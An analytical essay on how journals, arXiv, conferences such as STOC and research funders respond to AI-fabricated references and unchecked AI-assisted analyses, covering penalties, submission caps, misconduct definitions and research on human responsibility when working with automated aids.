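Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of The Lancet, described its practice in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, an interview by 林 (2026) for a Chinese business newspaper. Editors of the Lancet journals reject a paper if they find invented references or other improper use of AI that the authors did not declare, even if they had already begun to accept the paper. If the problem seems widespread at the authors' institution, the editors may suggest that it teach people how to use AI properly. The journals screen references with software, but Kleinert says existing tools can't reliably recognise the most realistic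 fakes.

Rejecting a paper for a fabricated reference keeps the error out of one journal, but the authors can send the paper to another the next day without removing the reference. Authors who know about this practice in advance have only a modest reason to check their references, since top journals reject most papers anyway.

The penalties at *Science Technology and Engineering* (科学技术与工程), a Chinese journal, are much heavier. *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) describes the statement the journal's editors issued on October 10. They reject a submission with fabricated references and enter its authors in a database of dishonest authors. If they have already published the paper, they retract it. They also bar all the authors involved from every journal of the same society for three to five years, or permanently in serious cases, and may report them to their employers and funders.

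The journal's definition of fabrication covers invented publications, real ones that don't say what the authors claim, and long lists of works that the authors never read. Software can search for an invented title, but only someone who reads the source will notice that it doesn't support the claim, and an editor can hardly ever prove that an author hasn't read something. The penalty will therefore mostly be applied for invented publications, which are the easiest to detect.

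Two days later, *Shilin* (史林), a Chinese history journal, issued a statement that prohibits authors from directly using AI-generated references they haven't verified. An author who skips this check breaks the rule even if the reference turns out to be real. The rule concerns method, like the one for forecasters whom researchers judged on how they worked. But the editors will normally learn that an author skipped the check only when a reference is wrong.

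arXiv's rule on responsibility is as broad as a rule can be. Everyone who signs a paper individually takes full responsibility for all of its contents, no matter how those contents came about. If an AI tool produces errors, misleading content or incorrect references and they end up in the paper, the authors answer for them. Under arXiv's code of conduct, a violation can lead to a warning or a suspension.

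In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). Such evidence includes an invented reference or a remark that the chatbot addressed to its user, such as a note under a table of made-up data reminding the author to fill in the real numbers.

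Dietterich said that after the year, authors could post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026), in which authors can ask for reinstatement and arXiv in a number of cases requires peer-reviewed work from them, typically until they have submitted three such papers. CERN Courier describes the suspensions as enforcement of existing policy, not a new rule.

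These suspensions could strengthen felt accountability, the step where general declarations seem weakest. An author knows the penalty, and knows that arXiv runs a detection program and that readers can file complaints. Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban because there are many rules and few ways to enforce them. Other scholars thought a year was too harsh for a first offence.

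But the threat makes people check only for the things that can get them suspended. Our researcher could protect herself in half an hour by looking up her references and searching the text for leftover chatbot remarks. Even if a reader found the 999s, he could not prove that she had failed to check an AI system's work, because a person can make the same mistake by hand. An author with an hour to spare before submission would therefore protect herself better by checking the reference list than by checking the data.

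Dietterich would answer that a visible failure is a sign of hidden ones. He argues that if the authors clearly did not check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is a sensible reason for a moderator to stop reading, but a weaker reason to trust papers without visible failures, since an author can remove those without checking anything else.

### How often a penalty has to be used

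Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply the suspensions consistently. He points to a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others, including arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg, which found nearly 150,000 invented references in preprints from 2025 alone. He infers from it that authors will post thousands of papers with such references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, he says, authors will have little incentive to change.

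Some invented numbers illustrate his argument. Suppose our researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that her paper contains a fabricated reference, and she would give up 50 working days to avoid a year's suspension. If arXiv punishes one such paper in ten, her expected loss from not checking is 0.02 × 0.10 × 50 = 0.1 working days, or about 48 minutes. Looking up thirty references takes half an hour, so checking is worthwhile. If arXiv punishes one in a hundred, the expected loss falls to about five minutes, and she is better off taking the risk.

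Real authors don't calculate like this. A few well-publicised suspensions might frighten them more than the odds justify, and the calculation leaves out embarrassment. Still, it suggests that arXiv would gain more from catching most fakes automatically than from lengthening the suspension. Doubling the suspension to two years can at best double the deterrent, while raising the share of fakes punished from 1% to 10% makes the deterrent ten times as strong. Sigurðsson says that suitable tools exist, but that they take a lot of work to test and deploy, and soon go out of date as AI systems improve and users adapt.

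Publishers also disagree about how to classify fabricated references. *Science Technology and Engineering* treats them as serious misconduct. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that PLOS does not do so automatically, because misconduct requires intent and the author's institution decides whether an issue qualifies. A penalty for automation bias has to reach authors who carelessly trusted a chatbot but did not mean to deceive anyone, and a ban that requires proof of intent would miss them.

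### Co-authors who had no part in the error

Suppose the doctoral student on the blood-pressure paper lets the AI agent complete the reference list, and one of the forty references is fake. arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. All six could therefore be banned from submitting for a year, including the two doctors, who supplied the records and never saw the agent's work. At *Science Technology and Engineering*, who is penalised depends on whether "all the authors involved" means everyone on the paper or only those who took part in the fabrication.

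The argument for punishing every author is that it gives each one a reason to ask who checked the references. If only the person who inserted the fabricated reference were liable, the other five could ignore the list, and the professor would have an incentive not to know how the student had compiled it. arXiv also can't tell who did what. If it spared five authors whenever the sixth took the blame, groups might choose the member with the least to lose to take it.

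However, joint punishment does not settle who should check the references. If all six look up the same forty references, they spend four hours in total on a job that takes one person forty minutes. If each assumes that another has done it, nobody does. The penalty also affects them unequally. A doctor who has never posted anything on arXiv loses nothing, while the student, who needs to show her work to future employers, may lose a job. Some researchers might also respond by refusing to work with people whose habits they don't know, which would be a loss to science.

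arXiv has already accepted that joint punishment has limits. Sigurðsson says it would not suspend the thousands of members of a large physics collaboration because of one bad paper. It would leave it to the collaboration to find the member who had posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main penalty, and might suspend that person itself. There have been several such cases, including some in which complete outsiders had listed a collaboration as an author without telling it.

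A smaller group could do something similar by naming in its paper the person who had checked the references. arXiv could then suspend her for a false statement without penalizing the two doctors. This would work only if she had really agreed to do it and the others couldn't pass the job to the most junior author.

### Two submissions a month

arXiv's other new rule applies to everyone and does not depend on catching anyone. Since October 1, 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains on arXiv's behalf that writing a paper used to take long enough to limit the numbers by itself, and that AI has removed this limit. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter generated almost 9,000 requests for support. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv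 improves its procedures.

In a summary of the rule, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, noted that rejected papers count toward the limit of two. Papers that a co-author submits do not count. The limit of three papers under consideration at any one time dates from 2024.

Dietterich told Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. Other people's papers can then wait for days or weeks. The moderators are volunteers who decide whether a paper is suitable for arXiv but do not peer-review it.

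The cap affects the chain only indirectly. An author who loses one of her two submission slots when moderators reject a paper has a reason to check it before submitting. Moderators with fewer papers to handle also have more time to notice an obvious fake. But a researcher who posts three papers a year will never reach the limit, however little she checks them.

The cap did not stop submissions from growing in its first month. In October, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. Submissions had been growing by roughly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is far too short to tell whether the cap slowed growth slightly or had no effect.

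The limit was always unlikely to have a large effect. If everyone kept to it, at least 21,076 people submitted papers in October, so most of the volume can't come from a few extremely productive authors. Co-authors can also take turns submitting, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. The blood-pressure paper's six authors could together submit twelve papers a month.

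Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap on principle. She argues that arXiv has fitted the size of the scientific record to its volunteers' time, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Researchers with AI agents can now go from question to result in days, and she regards this as human science because people still choose the questions and judge the results.

Much depends on whether researchers check the papers they submit. If a researcher's agent can produce an analysis every night but she needs a week to check one properly, she can answer for about four a month. Someone who posts thirty a month either leaves most of them unchecked or has found a much faster way to check. A cap of two a month holds back a careful researcher with four good papers and still lets through two careless papers from someone who checks nothing. It is a crude substitute for knowing who has checked what,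 but moderators can apply it almost instantly.

### Five papers and a video

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have combined a submission limit with other demands. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem or why anyone cares about it. Such a paper may be correct, but the committee worries that its authors couldn't explain it to an audience or answer basic questions, and that reviewers would be overwhelmed by submissions. It calls the new rules experiments.

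STOC 2027 allows each person to be an author on at most five submissions, while CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25. STOC counts every name on a paper, so co-authors can't get around the limit by taking turns to submit. A professor who adds her name to a student's paper uses one of her five places, which gives her some reason to stay off papers she hardly knows. But she may also have to leave her name off a sixth paper that she checked line by line, and its readers then lose someone who could have answered for it.

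STOC reviewers also see the authors' names, partly because the committee thinks authors should be willing to stand behind their work. The organisers post every submission publicly, accepted or not. Anyone can therefore read a bad paper and see who wrote it, whereas at a conference with anonymous, confidential submissions it can disappear without damaging anyone's reputation. This should make authors feel more accountable, although naming reviewers had at most a small effect in the journal trials. Public posting may help more with finding errors, since outsiders can examine the proofs and reviewers can run them through AI tools without breaching confidentiality.

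Despite the rules, STOC had 1,665 submissions before the videos were due, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had expected. There might have been many more without the rules. Submissions to two other theory conferences had recently grown by 50% and 66%, but those to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had tripled to 60,000. The final number for STOC may be lower, because a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

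The video requirement is the most original of the rules. Under STOC's instructions, at least one author must appear on screen and explain the paper for 20 to 30 minutes, including the proof's main ideas, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. The video stays confidential, and reviewers can reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

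Unlike a declaration, a talk gives others something to assess. Preparing one also usually shows authors what they don't understand. An author who has to explain why each step of a proof follows from the last may notice that one doesn't. The rule therefore affects how authors check their work, and they knew about it from the call for papers, before they had finished writing.

Explaining a proof is close to checking it, because the whole argument is on the page. This is less true of data analysis. Our researcher could give an excellent talk about night work, regression and the reasons for adjusting for body weight, and show a graph with a 17-point difference, without opening the data file. A journal that borrowed the idea would have to ask for something more specific, such as a recording of her scrolling through the original columns and explaining what the agent did to each.

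The video requirement also has gaps. Only one author has to speak, so the others may understand nothing. Nobody asks the speaker any questions, although the committee fears that authors will fail when questioned, and a confident person could read out a script written by an AI system. Reviewers don't have to watch. If they did, watching every video once, at 25 minutes each, would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, but it is possible, and authors would have more reason to prepare if they knew somebody would watch.

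The instructions also forbid authors to use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. This is fair to the other authors, who had to finish by November 2. But an author who finds a hole in her argument while rehearsing her talk a week later has done what the rule should make her do. She can then only withdraw the paper or talk quickly through that step and hope that nobody notices. If the organisers let authors submit a marked correction with the video, they would find out how many errors the talks had uncovered.

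## Funders' rules and research misconduct

A funder can attach conditions to its money before researchers have any results, whereas journals and arXiv first see a finished paper. It could therefore ask researchers, while they still have no conclusion to defend, how they will check an AI system's work. But so far the large public funders have aimed most of their AI rules at grant applications and given much vaguer instructions to researchers who already hold a grant.

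### Writing the application

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has the strictest rule. Since September 2025, NIH (2025) has refused to treat an application as the applicants' original ideas if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. The notice does not define "substantially". NIH uses software to look for AI-written text. If NIH finds some after awarding a grant, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by US health agencies. NIH can disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant without waiting for the outcome.

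The same notice limits each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a funded project, to six applications a year. NIH had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in one round. But only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). The limit, like arXiv's, therefore affects few people and gives the rest no new reason to check anything.

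The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most other sciences, has looser rules. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) encourages applicants to state whether and how they used generative AI, and makes them responsible for the accuracy of the whole proposal.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, expects applicants to declare substantive uses of generative AI, such as analysing data or generating code, but not its use for translation or help with English. UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* bars applicants from having AI generate an application, or a section of one, without human involvement. UKRI, Wellcome and five other British organisations set similar limits in Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, which they revised in June 2026.

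An NIH applicant who admits that AI wrote a section risks losing the application, whereas UKRI promises that a declaration will not affect the assessment and forbids its reviewers even to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) support UKRI's approach, recommending that funders let applicants disclose AI use without being disadvantaged. They cite research suggesting that readers may give a text a lower score if they know AI helped to write it. Disclosure matters for checking, because a colleague can't examine an AI system's work as such if she thinks a person did it. But an applicant has little reason to feel answerable for a declaration that nobody is allowed to take into account.

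### Doing the research

NIH's 2025 notice does not cover grant-funded analyses. In May 2026, NIH and ORI staff published advice that does. NIH (2026) suggests that researchers describe how they used AI in the research and data analysis, include a section on how to reproduce the work, and carefully confirm that information is accurate. These suggestions appear in a news post under a heading about what researchers "can do". Our blood-pressure researcher would learn from the post that she should check for accuracy, but not which things to compare.

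NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) changed the agency's definition of misconduct, which since December 2025 has covered fabrication, falsification and plagiarism that a researcher commits "through the use or assistance of other persons, entities, or tools", including AI. The definition applies to performing and reporting research as well as to proposals, so a grant holder can't escape it by blaming software for made-up data. NSF's 2023 notice also makes grant holders responsible for the integrity of the results they report. But neither notice requires them to disclose AI use in an analysis or to check the output in any particular way.

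Another change in the December notice may do more to expose errors. Researchers with new NSF grants must share all the data behind a publication when it appears, unless they have justified an exception in their data plan. If the blood-pressure study had such a grant, any reader could sort the column and find the 999s. But readers would not find the 300 deleted rows if the researchers had shared only the cleaned file. Medical records are also an obvious candidate for an exception.

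NSF may soon go further and require researchers to deposit the datasets behind their articles in its own repository as soon as they publish. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) describes this requirement in the draft of NSF's new grant guide. The guide was still a draft on September 10, when *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026) reported that FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, had asked for changes.

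UKRI's AI policy covers grant applications but not analyses done with a grant. UKRI expects an applicant who uses AI to analyse pilot data for her proposal to declare it, but when she analyses the main data two years later, she has to rely on UKRI's general policy on good research practice. Funders could easily write broader AI policies. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a much smaller British funder, covers both applications and funded work in *Our generative AI policy*.

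The European Commission's guidelines are the most useful to someone analysing data, but they are not binding. Under them, researchers should report any AI tool they used substantially, which includes using it to interpret an analysis, and should share their prompts and the tool's output where relevant. For our researcher, the output would include the code that misread the 999s, which the ICMJE's disclosure rules do not mention. The guidelines also stress cross-validating automated data analysis because it is hard to see how a model reached its answer. But they mention this while describing the limitations of AI models, and don't explain how to do it.

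| Funder | Writing an application | Analyses done with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | No application or section that AI substantially developed | Advice to describe the AI's role and confirm accuracy |
| NSF | Disclosure encouraged, applicants responsible for accuracy | Misconduct through AI tools counts, but no AI-specific duty to disclose or check |
| UKRI | Substantive use declared, human involvement required | Outside the AI policy |
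| European Commission (not binding) | Substantial use declared | Substantial use reported, prompts and output shared where relevant, cross-validation recommended |

### A reading that nobody took

If an AI system's error gets into print, the authors may face an investigation for misconduct. NIH belongs to the US Public Health Service, a group of federal health agencies that share rules on misconduct. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Honest error is not misconduct. A finding of misconduct requires evidence that the researcher more likely than not departed significantly from the accepted practices of her field, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

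Suppose NIH funds the blood-pressure study, and our researcher asks the AI system to add how the night workers were doing a year later. Neither clinic measured anyone twice, but the system writes that the workers' average had risen to 138. She publishes the figure without opening the data file, where she would have seen that there was no second reading.

The figure she reported is made up. She could object that the system made it up and she only reported it. NSF's new wording rules out this defence for its own grants. The Public Health Service definition does not mention tools, but NIH and ORI say that generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained them another way may be fabrication or falsification, so her objection would probably fail there too.

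Whether she departed significantly from accepted practice is more debatable. Most scientists would be shocked that nobody on the team had looked up a published measurement. But professors routinely sign papers without opening the data because they trust the colleague who did the analysis, and she could reply that she trusted the AI system in the same way. That reply is weaker because NIH advises researchers to check AI output and the journals require it. A rule can therefore help to prove misconduct even if it never led anyone to check the output.

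Her state of mind is the hardest part. She did not intend to publish a false figure or know that it was false, so the case depends on whether she was reckless. The government added a definition of recklessness when it revised the rules in the Federal Register (2024). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 93.231* (2024), a researcher is reckless if she proposes, performs, reviews or reports research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". The Online Ethics Center's *Federal Policy on Research Misconduct* contrasts this with negligence, which is not misconduct. A reckless person is aware of a large and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person should have been aware of it but was not.

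So the same unchecked figure can lead to different findings, depending on what she knew and did.

| What she knew and did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Had no idea that the system could invent a reading | Negligent at most |
| Knew that AI systems invent things, but thought this one was reliable with data | Unclear |
| Saw a note from the system that it had estimated the figure, and published it as a measurement | Reckless, or worse |
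| Compared twenty other figures with the file and happened to miss this one | Honest error |

The unclear case is probably the most common. On the definition's wording, failing to check the figure does not seem reckless by itself. It becomes reckless when the researcher has a particular reason to doubt the figure, such as the system's note or an invention she caught last week. An investigator could argue that AI systems are well known to invent things, that looking for a second reading takes a minute, and that someone who knows the risk and does nothing is indifferent to it. But if knowing this general risk were enough, nearly every unchecked use of AI would be reckless, and recklessness would hardly differ from negligence. A person with automation bias may also care a great deal about accuracy and believe that the system has already ensured it.

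Official guidance doesn't settle whether failing to check AI output counts as research misconduct. NIH and ORI write that reckless use of AI tools "may cross the line into research misconduct" if it deviates from accepted practice, but in their post they don't address this question or describe a decided case. ORI was still preparing fuller guidance on AI in May.

The standard is broader than that of PLOS, whose head of publication ethics said that misconduct requires intent, but it still fits automation bias poorly. The weak form of the bias, in which the researcher never looks, will often be only negligence. The strong form, in which she sees that the file has no second reading and sides with the system anyway, is much closer to recklessness. Accountability should work best against the weak form, so the threat of a misconduct finding is weakest for the researchers it could most easily persuade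 to check.

A researcher accused of fabrication may say that she made an honest mistake, as the Office of Research Integrity (2025) notes respondents sometimes do. If investigators accept this, they will not find misconduct. A note made at the time, listing the twenty figures she compared, would be much better evidence than her memory, so keeping such a record is in a careful researcher's own interest.

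### Mistakes outside the definition

The 17-point error does more damage to the paper than the invented 138, but it is much less likely to count as misconduct, because nobody made up the 999s and the code only misread them. Deleting the 300 rows comes closer to misconduct, because falsification includes omitting data in a way that misrepresents the research. But our researcher believed the rows were duplicates, so deleting them was probably an honest error.

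Recklessness also requires a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, not just of an ordinary mistake. A researcher could know that AI-written code often mishandles missing values, not care, and still fall outside the definition if the only result was an incorrect average. Misconduct rules therefore give researchers little reason to look for this kind of error, which AI-assisted analysis can easily produce.

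There is a good argument for leaving them that way. If every serious mistake could end a career, researchers would have a strong motive to hide mistakes they discovered after publication. But then someone else has to make sure researchers look for ordinary errors.

The requirement of a known risk could reward ignorance. A researcher who has skipped every course on AI can more plausibly claim that she didn't know it might invent a reading. Her university can weaken this excuse by making such a course compulsory, though that wouldn't guarantee that she opened the file.

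### Who can pay for a check

An investigator has some advantages over her university. She has the file on her computer and knows, or can ask, how each clinic recorded its readings. She can also feel answerable, which an institution can do only through the people who work there. If she leads the project, she can tell her team to check. But she usually can't create the time for it, because having a doctoral student spend two days comparing files means taking two days from something else the grant requires.

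A university can hire statisticians to check AI-assisted analyses independently, and a funder can pay for them. Suppose a university publishes 500 such analyses a year and each check takes two days. That is 1,000 days of work, or five full-time statisticians at 200 working days each. If a $500,000 grant produces five analyses and a statistician costs $700 a day, checking them all costs $7,000, or 1.4% of the grant. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a funder could afford the checks, while no individual researcher could set up such a service.

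Existing rules make little use of this capacity. The European Commission asks research organisations to train staff at every career level, especially in verifying AI output, and to track their use of AI to see where training is needed. It also asks funders to pay for training. It does not recommend that research organisations or funders provide someone to do the checking. In the United States, the proposal for the 2024 misconduct rules would have made institutions that receive grants responsible for the research integrity assurances, or formal commitments to follow the misconduct rules, of organisations they pass money to, according to the Federal Register. Under that proposal, a university that received the blood-pressure grant and paid the two clinics would have been responsible for the clinics' assurances, but not for what the clinics typed when a reading was missing.

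Penalties apply to institutions as well as individuals. If an allegation of misconduct involving AI in a UKRI application or its assessment is upheld, UKRI may ban the researcher from applying, possibly permanently, and remove her from a funded project. It may also end her organisation's funding for her research and reclaim unspent money. This gives the organisation a reason to prevent misconduct, but also a reason not to find any. The conflict is serious because publishers and funders often leave investigations to the researcher's own institution. Checking before publication largely avoids the problem, since the university only has to spend time fixing an error that its statistician finds in a draft.

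A university that can't afford to check every paper could pick one in ten at random just before submission. In the example above, that would take 100 days a year, or half a statistician's time. Every author would know that someone might soon ask for the original file, whereas now they can assume that most journals won't. Nobody in the accountability experiments faced a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so it's uncertain how many authors would check their work more carefully. If the university checked every paper, researchers might leave the errors to the statistician, as people did when they followed a reliable colleague.

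A funder could require all this without proving anyone's state of mind. NIH can already disallow costs or suspend a grant over an AI-written application while ORI is still considering whether there was misconduct. If checking were a condition of the grant, NIH could presumably do the same to a project with no record of a check, even if the researcher had only been negligent. Such a condition could go in the Grants Policy Statement, which sets the standard terms for all NIH grants and which NIH (2026) last revised in March.

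The condition would have to specify a check, or researchers would satisfy it by reading one paragraph. NIH could, for instance, require someone who did not run the AI system to compare the original data with the cleaned file and the published figures, and let applicants budget for that person's time. In the blood-pressure study, this person would find that 300 rows were missing, the highest reading was 999, and no one had a second reading.

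## Responsibility for work that the named person cannot check

Requiring a check only helps if someone can do it. Journals' and funders' rules mostly tell an author that she is responsible and leave her to find the time, skill and access she needs. If she lacks any of these, feeling answerable won't help her find the error, and naming her may only determine in advance who takes the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

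A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to people who are blamed when a complex automated system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. The blame harms the nearest human and protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. The automatic system had received the correct information and shut the reactor down because of it, but the display did not show that information to the operators.

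Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the focus on them let others escape attention, including the designers of the control room, managers who had cut corners on testing valves, and the regulators.

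Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see this on their screens, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after long inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The person most at risk of unfair blame may therefore be someone who seemed to be in control.

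Some experiments support this. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. According to *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people hold the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. But Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, found that blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether they were human or machine. These findings may be compatible, because people expect a driver to watch the road. A rule that authors must verify AI output creates a similar expectation, and readers can blame an author for not meeting it even if she couldn't.

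In the blood-pressure study, the doctoral student who ran the AI agent is the most likely to take the blame, even though she doesn't know how the clinics recorded missing readings and doesn't decide when the paper goes out. If someone discovers the 999s after publication, her university can announce that a student made a mistake, and the professor who set the deadline and the company that sold the agent may not have to explain anything.

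### How much of the decision is the human's

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person contributes to decisions that she makes with an automated aid. They call this her causal responsibility, as distinct from the duties that her job assigns to her. For a simple choice, such as accepting or rejecting an item in a factory, the formula is:

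human share = H(X given Y) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the aid's output. H(X), the entropy of X, measures how uncertain an outsider would be about her decision:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible decision, and the sum runs over all of them. The result is 1 bit if she accepts and rejects equally often, and 0 if she always does the same thing. H(X given Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the outsider has seen the aid's output. If she always follows the aid, no uncertainty remains and her share is 0. If she ignores it, all the uncertainty remains and her share is 1. (H(X given Y) also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both together. Some of Douer and Meyer's later papers misprint H(Y) as H(X).)

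Suppose 40% of the items are defective, and accepting a defective item is twice as bad as rejecting a good one. A worker on her own could judge about 69% of items correctly. A weak aid does equally well, and a strong aid gets 87% right. The table shows the results if she combines her own impression with the aid's output as well as possible.

| | Weak aid | Strong aid |
|---|---|---|
| Items the aid flags as defective | 46% | 43% |
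| Flagged items she rejects | 79% | 98% |
| Unflagged items she rejects | 16% | 1% |
| H(X) | 0.99 bits | 0.98 bits |
| H(X given Y) | 0.69 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Her share | 69% | 12% |

With the weak aid, an outsider who sees a flag can't be sure that the user will reject the item, but with the strong aid he can predict her decision almost perfectly. The better aid reduces her share of the responsibility from 69% to 12%, although her skill hasn't changed. Douer and Meyer's extreme example is a weapons operator in an isolated room who presses a button whenever a light goes on. The operator has no share of the responsibility, despite authorising every shot.

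The measure captures influence rather than usefulness, so a worker who ignored both the item and the aid and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it can't show who was responsible for a particular error.

The calculation also treats the worker's own ability as fixed, but our blood-pressure researcher can improve hers. When she has read only the AI system's paragraph, she knows almost nothing about the data independently, but after sorting the column she knows for certain that it contains impossible readings. If the factory worker could match the strong aid on her own, her ideal share would be 47% instead of 12%.

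### Users who intervene too much

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared these ideal shares with what people do. Sixty students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed an aid's classification. Half the students had a harder version of the task. Each student used two aids and learned after each item whether their judgment was correct.

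| Student's own ability | Aid | Ideal share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |

Most groups came fairly close to the ideal. The exception was students with low ability and a strong aid, who took almost four times the share they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the aid every time.

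The same thing happened in a later experiment with 30 pairs of students, in which one student worked and the other watched. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, report that the workers, who all had low ability, took a 49% share with the strong aid. The paper's error rates imply that the workers judged about 81% of items correctly, while the aid alone would have judged 87% correctly.

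Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability. They also suggest that people who feel they contribute little may interfere more than necessary in order to be more involved, or may stop paying attention. The experiments showed the excessive interference but did not test whether a wish to be involved caused it.

This is the opposite of automation bias, possibly because two in five items were defective, the evidence was already on the screen, and students saw every mistake immediately. Douer and Meyer expect people to rely on the aid more when defects are rare.

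Still, the result suggests a risk in telling someone who can't check the work well that everything depends on her. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment often replaced an AI's right answer with a wrong one, even though nobody had threatened them with blame. A researcher who knows little statistics might respond to a strong demand for accountability by removing a correct adjustment that she doesn't understand.

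Sometimes a user should rely less on a strong aid. In a further experiment, Douer and Meyer set the aid to give much more weight to catching defects, so it also flagged 65% of the good items. The ideal share of responsibility for a low-ability user rose to 73%, and students took 85%. A researcher may be in a similar position if her AI system's developers rewarded it for finishing tasks, but she would rather it stopped to ask about an odd value.

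### What observers see

The students who observed the workers could see the items, the aid's output and every decision. On a scale from 1 to 7, the workers rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong one, while the observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. The observers did not hold the workers significantly more responsible overall than the workers held themselves, but they adjusted less for the quality of the aid. Douer and Meyer suspect that a manager who isn't in the room would adjust even less.

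Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) looked for this in an Israeli dairy in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*. When an alert reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator starts a cleaning cycle. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and cleaning a tank that still holds milk wastes about 5,000 shekels' worth of milk on average. Climbing up to look costs 750 shekels in lost production. The researchers calculated that the operator should obey every alert, even one he doubts, so his share of the responsibility is zero.

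They then described three incidents to five people at the dairy. In one, an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined a full tank. The control-room operator among the five assigned him little responsibility, but the other four, including two managers, held him fully responsible. In another, the operator had climbed up to check and found that the alert was right. Three of the five still held him responsible for the delay, so operators at this dairy could apparently be blamed whether or not they checked.

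Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but the managers had a point about the ruined milk. The shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts four hours, so one call to him could have prevented the loss. An average share of zero across all alerts doesn't mean the operator had no way to check this alert. Likewise, our researcher's small share in an analysis doesn't excuse her if a colleague could have told her about the 999s in a minute.

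### Approving the only option

An AI system can also reduce a person's responsibility by narrowing her choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving only four, two or one. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever participants did, and the researchers then asked them how responsible they felt.

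People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. Responses did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six options. According to the abstract, the number of options did not change people's views of the AI's responsibility either, but in the results section there is a significant difference between those with one option and those with six.

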